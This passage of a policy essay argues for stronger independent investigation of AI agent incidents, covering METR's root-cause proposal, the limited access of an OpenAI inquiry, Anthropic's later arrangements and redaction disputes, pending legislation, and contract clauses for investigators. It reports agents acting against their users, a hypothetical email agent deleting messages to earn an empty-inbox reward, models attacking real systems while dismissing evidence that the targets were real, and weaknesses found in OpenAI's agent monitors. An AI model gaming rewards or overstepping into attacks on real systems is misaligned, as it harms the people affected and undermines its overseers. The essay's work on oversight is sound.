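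The strongest objection to a public body is that it would struggle to hire people who can interpret a model's behaviour, because there are few of them and AI companies pay well. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting it work with outside experts such as METR. It could also face political pressure, which fixed terms for its leaders could reduce. A public body is the best choice for the most serious incidents because it is the only one of the five models that could secure all four sources of independence. Until one exists, philanthropic money with strong contractual rights is probably the best available arrangement.

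### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR had proposed much deeper investigations on 28 July, the day before its researchers first went to OpenAI. Under the proposal, as The Decoder describes it, developers would log every incident in which an agent acted against the intentions of its users or developer, and investigate the most serious ones thoroughly. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them in depth. METR had already documented 44 such incidents across major developers in May.

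The investigators would first establish what happened, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions. They would then look for causes in training. Suppose the email agent introduced earlier began deleting unanswered messages to make its user's inbox look tidy. Investigators could search its training records for tasks that rewarded an empty inbox, and check how often it had deleted messages to earn the reward. They could then train another version without those tasks, a method called ablation. If the new version stopped deleting messages, the tasks were probably a cause.

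The OpenAI inquiry provided only part of the access METR wanted.

| METR's proposal | The OpenAI inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident | Most of the relevant transcripts, by the third visit |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
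| Test whether the planned repairs address the causes | Outside the scope |
| Take weeks or months | Six days on the premises |

METR accepted that narrower initial inquiries could give the public basic facts sooner. The OpenAI inquiry makes sense as one of these, but a deeper one would still need to follow.

Even investigators with full access may not find a cause. After its models attacked real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of what it called "biased reasoning", in which a model dismissed evidence that its targets were real. It found no single root cause, though adding more training on good behaviour reduced the problem in a separate test. A contract should therefore require investigators to test plausible causes, without promising that they will find one.

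Developers' main objection is that training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets. Leaks are a real risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they reached no sensitive information. Developers can reasonably keep the most sensitive records on their own premises, provided investigators can stay long enough to use them.

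### What has changed since August

Anthropic has offered METR better access for its inquiry into Claude's attacks on real systems. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but under the contract both sides must agree to any extension. METR's list of publications up to 5 November included no report on these incidents.

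The inquiry was useful before METR had published anything. A developer that must hand over complete records has a good reason to check them more carefully itself. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the company's earlier search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. It also withdrew its July judgement that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models.

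Other recent work shows how much the terms still vary. For a lightweight review in October, METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that they had not changed their conclusions. But a contract that lets the developer veto publication makes the review a consultancy, even if the developer never uses the veto. The reviewers had started before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

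METR had far more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It examined internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

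METR still criticised Anthropic despite those redactions. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also judged that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL. These conclusions were inconvenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month.

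However, outsiders cannot easily check them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. Helping others go faster is a legitimate safety concern, but Anthropic itself decided that it justified withholding the details. The argument would be easier to trust if an outside referee could read the redacted text.

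McCandlish also said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised as part of its commitment to slow the pace of AI development. So neither that study nor the October review shows how the new commitment will work.

Outsiders have since examined OpenAI's internal systems for monitoring its agents, a subject that the August inquiry excluded. An employee of METR and one of Redwood spent three weeks testing the systems and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's summary of 22 October.

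The law has changed less than the contracts. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, told The Indian Express that reporting such incidents was still voluntary and should be mandatory. He co-sponsors one bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act, and wants to co-sponsor another, the AI Kill Switch Act. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident for a planned Senate subcommittee investigation, with answers due by 1 October. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the chance of Congress passing AI safety legislation before the November election might be remote.

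California's legislature has advanced SB 813, a bill on independent verification of AI, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. For now, an investigator should assume it has only the rights in its contract.

### Clauses to demand

Investigators should ask for these terms before their first visit. The periods are suggestions.

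- The investigator accepts no payment that depends on its findings, and publishes the value of all support from the developer, including free model use.
- The developer preserves every model, log and training record that may be relevant until the investigation ends.
- The starting questions cover the developer's safeguards, decisions and repairs as well as the model's behaviour.
- The investigator can add questions and follow evidence outside the starting dates. If the developer refuses, the investigator can publish the refusal.
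- The developer explains how it selected each set of records. The investigator can test a random sample for completeness and demand more records if it finds gaps.
- The investigator can run every model involved, under supervision and in a secure environment, and can search the relevant training data.
- Employees can speak to the investigator without a manager present and share confidential information without punishment.
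- The investigator has enough computing to analyse the records, and can use at least one model from a different developer.
- The investigation lasts at least eight weeks, and the investigator can extend it by another eight without the developer's agreement. It may publish basic facts after two weeks.
- The developer can correct factual errors and redact specific trade secrets, personal data and dangerous technical details. It cannot edit conclusions or veto publication.
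- The investigator can disclose where each redaction falls, the developer's reason for it, and whether any conclusion depends on the missing material.
- An outside referee, chosen before work starts, reads the unredacted report and settles disputes over redactions within 14 days.
- The investigator can publish 30 days after giving the developer its final draft, even if the developer has not replied.
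- The investigator can return after six months to test the repairs and publish the results on the same terms.
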